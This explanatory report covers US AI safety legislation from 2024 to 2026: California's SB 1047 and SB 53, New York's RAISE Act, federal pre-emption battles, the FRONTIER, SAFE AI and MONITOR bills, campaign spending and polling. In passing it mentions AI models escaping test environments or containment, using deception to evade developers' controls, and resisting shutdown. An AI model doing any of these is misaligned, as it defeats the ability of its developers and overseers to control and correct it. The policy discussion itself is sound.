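Most organisations that supported the bill had other concerns. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored it with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which works on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also supported it. A reader of Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional thought AI safety was becoming part of a larger faction that was simply "anti AI", because "there are not really that many doomers". Another reader replied that most AI safety people weren't against AI. Both could be right, since a group can lead a coalition without making up most of it.

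California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged him to protect the state's AI industry.

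### Narrower laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used the report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed in September.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Its original text, like SB 1047, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

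| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
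| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from about $10 million to $1 million under SB 53. The bill's main duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so universities and most start-ups are exempt, which removed much of Li's objection. Developers of open models no longer had to fear lawsuits over what others did with their models.

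Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by complying with federal or European arrangements instead, but both it and Meta spoke well of the law after he signed it. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and several trade groups remained opposed. The law required little new from the leading companies, because they had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

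In the policy threshold model, the second bill had a lower cost than the first and removed a smaller share of the risk, so people with low estimates could accept it. Nothing suggests that Li or the companies had become more worried about extinction between the two bills. People with a high p(doom) gained a source of information and a law that later ones could build on, but they lost the only clause that would have stopped a dangerous release.

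### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters, among them Senator Ted Cruz and Andreessen Horowitz, argued that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies competing with China. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt.

The groups that fought the ban each had something different to lose.

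| Opponents | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|
| State officials, including 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors | Their own power to make and enforce laws |
| Child safety groups such as Common Sense Media | Limits on what chatbots may do with children |
| Musicians and actors | Laws against AI imitations, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice |
| Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon | A check on technology companies they distrust |
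| AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | State rules for frontier models |

Only for the safety groups did p(doom) matter much, and even they could have opposed the ban on other grounds.

Cruz tried to split the alliance. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's musicians, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and imitation. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies would use that phrase to challenge the exempt laws, and Blackburn withdrew a day after making the deal. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and others who had wanted the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

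Blocking a measure takes less agreement than writing one because opponents only have to agree that the proposal is worse than what exists now. They don't have to rank their reasons or choose a replacement. Suppose the same groups tried to write a federal AI law and had to settle six questions, such as who enforces it and whether chatbot users must prove their age. If they had an 80% chance of agreeing on each question, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all six would be only 26% (0.8⁶). Trading concessions would improve the odds, but a group that wants age checks and a group that considers them surveillance may have nothing to trade.

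The American system also favours those trying to block a law. A federal bill normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, and the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so opponents can block it at any one of these stages. Supporters of pre-emption faced these obstacles in 2025, and supporters of a federal safety law face them now.

### Pre-emption as a bargaining chip

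Supporters tried again in late 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the companies still needed an act of Congress.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll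 Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Even the definitions mattered to people worried about a loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of "critical safety incidents" left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act count. But an incident could qualify under the draft without anyone being hurt.

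The two sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. All developers of these models would have to report incidents and publish information about their models. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, according to the forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. The analysis calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", though it would also give the government an emergency power. The act would override state law on three specific functions instead of everything to do with development.

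Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors. Obernolte wanted to prevent catastrophic risk without hurting innovation. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state" patchwork. These reasons would appeal to a legislator with no opinion about extinction, since uniform rules are also convenient for business.

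Senators were working on a similar bargain. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and pre-empt state AI laws. Companies would have to do more than under the FRONTIER Act in exchange for the same pre-emption.

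On 16 September ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from 20 organisations and five individuals. The signers asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked the leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also signed, although his institute wants a worldwide halt. Signing was easy for him because the letter described its demands as a "minimum threshold". Like the 2023 extinction statement, the letter gave no probability, and it called the risks only "plausibly existential".

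The blocking alliance of 2025 had therefore agreed on some positive demands, if only broad ones. It had also survived an obvious attempt to divide it. Recent pre-emption proposals usually exempt child safety laws, so Common Sense Media could have accepted that exemption and stopped opposing pre-emption.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban in 2025, so the draft bill that leaked in October 2026 disappointed many of Anthropic's allies. Hashim reports that the bill would have cancelled SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In exchange, it offered third-party evaluations, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

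Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous release, and the court would have given no special weight to the department's judgement. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from allowing the release. He said this made him "viscerally angry".

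The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. It had good rules on company security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research, the dangers that most worry Anthropic's leaders. The company had recently suffered from unpredictable treatment by the Trump administration, so a wish for protection from officials explains the clause on courts better than a low p(doom) does. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November plan then called for a federal floor that states could exceed.

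### The federal bills of late 2026

By December the most prominent bills covered most of the list of demands.

| Bill | Main demand | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Disclosure and outside testing, with a power to block models | Trahan (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government testing, binding standards and a power to block models, with a possible slowdown | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
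| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |

The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Pre-emption may have been a condition of his support. If so, Trahan lost a Republican partner by dropping it but gained the approval of the groups that signed the September letter.

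Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills without a ban. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations. The government's AI testing centre could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to banning fully automated research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

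The bill's weakness is its timetable. An emergency power to halt models would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year would find little of use in the bill except the emergency power.

The bill's three sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself, and mentioned models that had broken out of test environments. Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, the only Republican, wanted companies to show that "they've done their homework", and liked that the bill leaves room for Utah's own safeguards. None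 of them gave a probability or mentioned extinction. Maloy's support suggests that letting states keep their own AI rules can attract Republicans to a bill as well as repel them.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years", partly because so many AI companies and workers are in his state. He also cited Congress's failure to regulate social media. According to Hashim and colleagues, the licence in his MONITOR Act would put existing practice into law, because the administration already acts much like a licensing authority. Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that the administration suspended two Anthropic models in June, even though its review of new models was officially voluntary. So an administration that opposed slowing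 AI down had controlled releases more directly than SB 1047 would have.

Sanders and Casar announced their plan in early September, just before Coxon resigned. It would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), the regulator would be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Sanders–Casar ban is stricter on paper than the Future of Life Institute's prohibition, which ends once its conditions are met. But as Common Dreams describes it, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can both surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, so a company might argue that its superhuman model was legal because it could not resist shutdown.

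Sanders defended the plan by saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. His supporters include people with modest estimates. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the left-wing Sunrise Movement and a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that "even a 5% chance" of an escaped bioweapon, AI-backed authoritarian rule or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. He wanted a pause on AI models and data centres. AI researchers' median estimate was also 5%, for an outcome much worse than two of those three, but most of them were not asking for a pause.

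Smaller bills found sponsors in both parties more easily. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track AI's ability to do AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a direct response to the July letter from AI company employees.

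None of these bills had become law by 4 December. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but Saxena reported in mid-September that none had reached the floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will help the bills' sponsors, but Trump can still veto anything that passes with narrow support.

### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected to vote on such bills. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It favours a single national framework over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Meta set up separate committees for state elections and had put about $65 million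 into them by early 2026.

Public First, the main rival to Leading the Future, supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it. Carson also leads ARI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million, about a sixth of the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised in 2025. Both networks have separate committees to support Republicans and Democrats.

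These donations follow commercial interests and views about state laws more closely than they follow donors' p(doom). Brockman helped fund the campaign against the sponsor of a mild disclosure law, and in November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on how capable AI may become. These positions are compatible if he thinks only national or industry-wide rules make sense, but nobody could have inferred his donation from the proposal. Anthropic's donation fits its leaders' fears, and it also helps candidates who might pass the kind of law Anthropic wants.

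The elections are a poor test of what voters think about AI risk or whether they want to regulate frontier models. The network's early advertisements against Bores, for example, attacked his former job at the data company Palantir over its work for immigration enforcement, which was more likely than the RAISE Act to sway Manhattan Democrats. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI policy in 2028 to far exceed that of the midterms.

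### What voters say they want

Polls give better evidence of public opinion, but the answers depend heavily on the options offered. In September 2026, 64% of American adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

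Some of this unease concerns jobs. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a Minnesota truck driver says his greatest concern is the loss of jobs, including his own. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. A politician who promised to slow AI down could win support from people who have hardly thought about extinction.

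The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much wording matters. The institute, which favours AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters in June about several similar restrictions.

| Question | For the restriction | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |
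| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for stopping more powerful AI falls from 82% to 21%, even though the three questions propose similar policies. The first question offers no alternative and describes a condition that sounds like common sense. In the second, voters who want some regulation have to choose the ban to get it. The third offers standards as an alternative, and most prefer them. If the same people answered the second and third questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

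The other polls fit this pattern. Data for Progress, a left-wing polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar plan, including 63% of Republicans. It announced the result the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can't explain much of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. But neither figure shows that voters would prefer a pause to the SAFE AI Act. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that Fox News voters chose a careful approach, by about four to one, over rapid progress to stay ahead of China, though few people will say they oppose being careful.

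Sponsors affect results mainly through the questions they choose. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition and asked about a pause. The AI Policy Institute wants mandatory standards and presented them as the sensible option between two extremes. Neither has to falsify anything to get a useful headline. AP-NORC has no such policy to promote, and it recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas the AI Policy Institute used people who had volunteered for online surveys. That makes AP-NORC's finding that 64% think AI is moving too fast more reliable than the 21% or 82% figures, but less informative about any particular bill.

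The two polls also differ on partisanship. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points between Democrats and Republicans on its main safety questions and called them negligible. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it is). Republicans may have heard that question as a judgement on Trump, who opposes a slowdown, while an off switch was not associated with either party.

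Even how unpopular pre-emption looks depends on how one groups the answers. Only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute would bar states from regulating AI, and the institute stresses that 70% want states to keep some authority. But 50% chose to let states regulate only until Congress passes a law. Together with the 16%, that makes 66% who might accept federal rules in place of state ones, if Congress writes those rules first.
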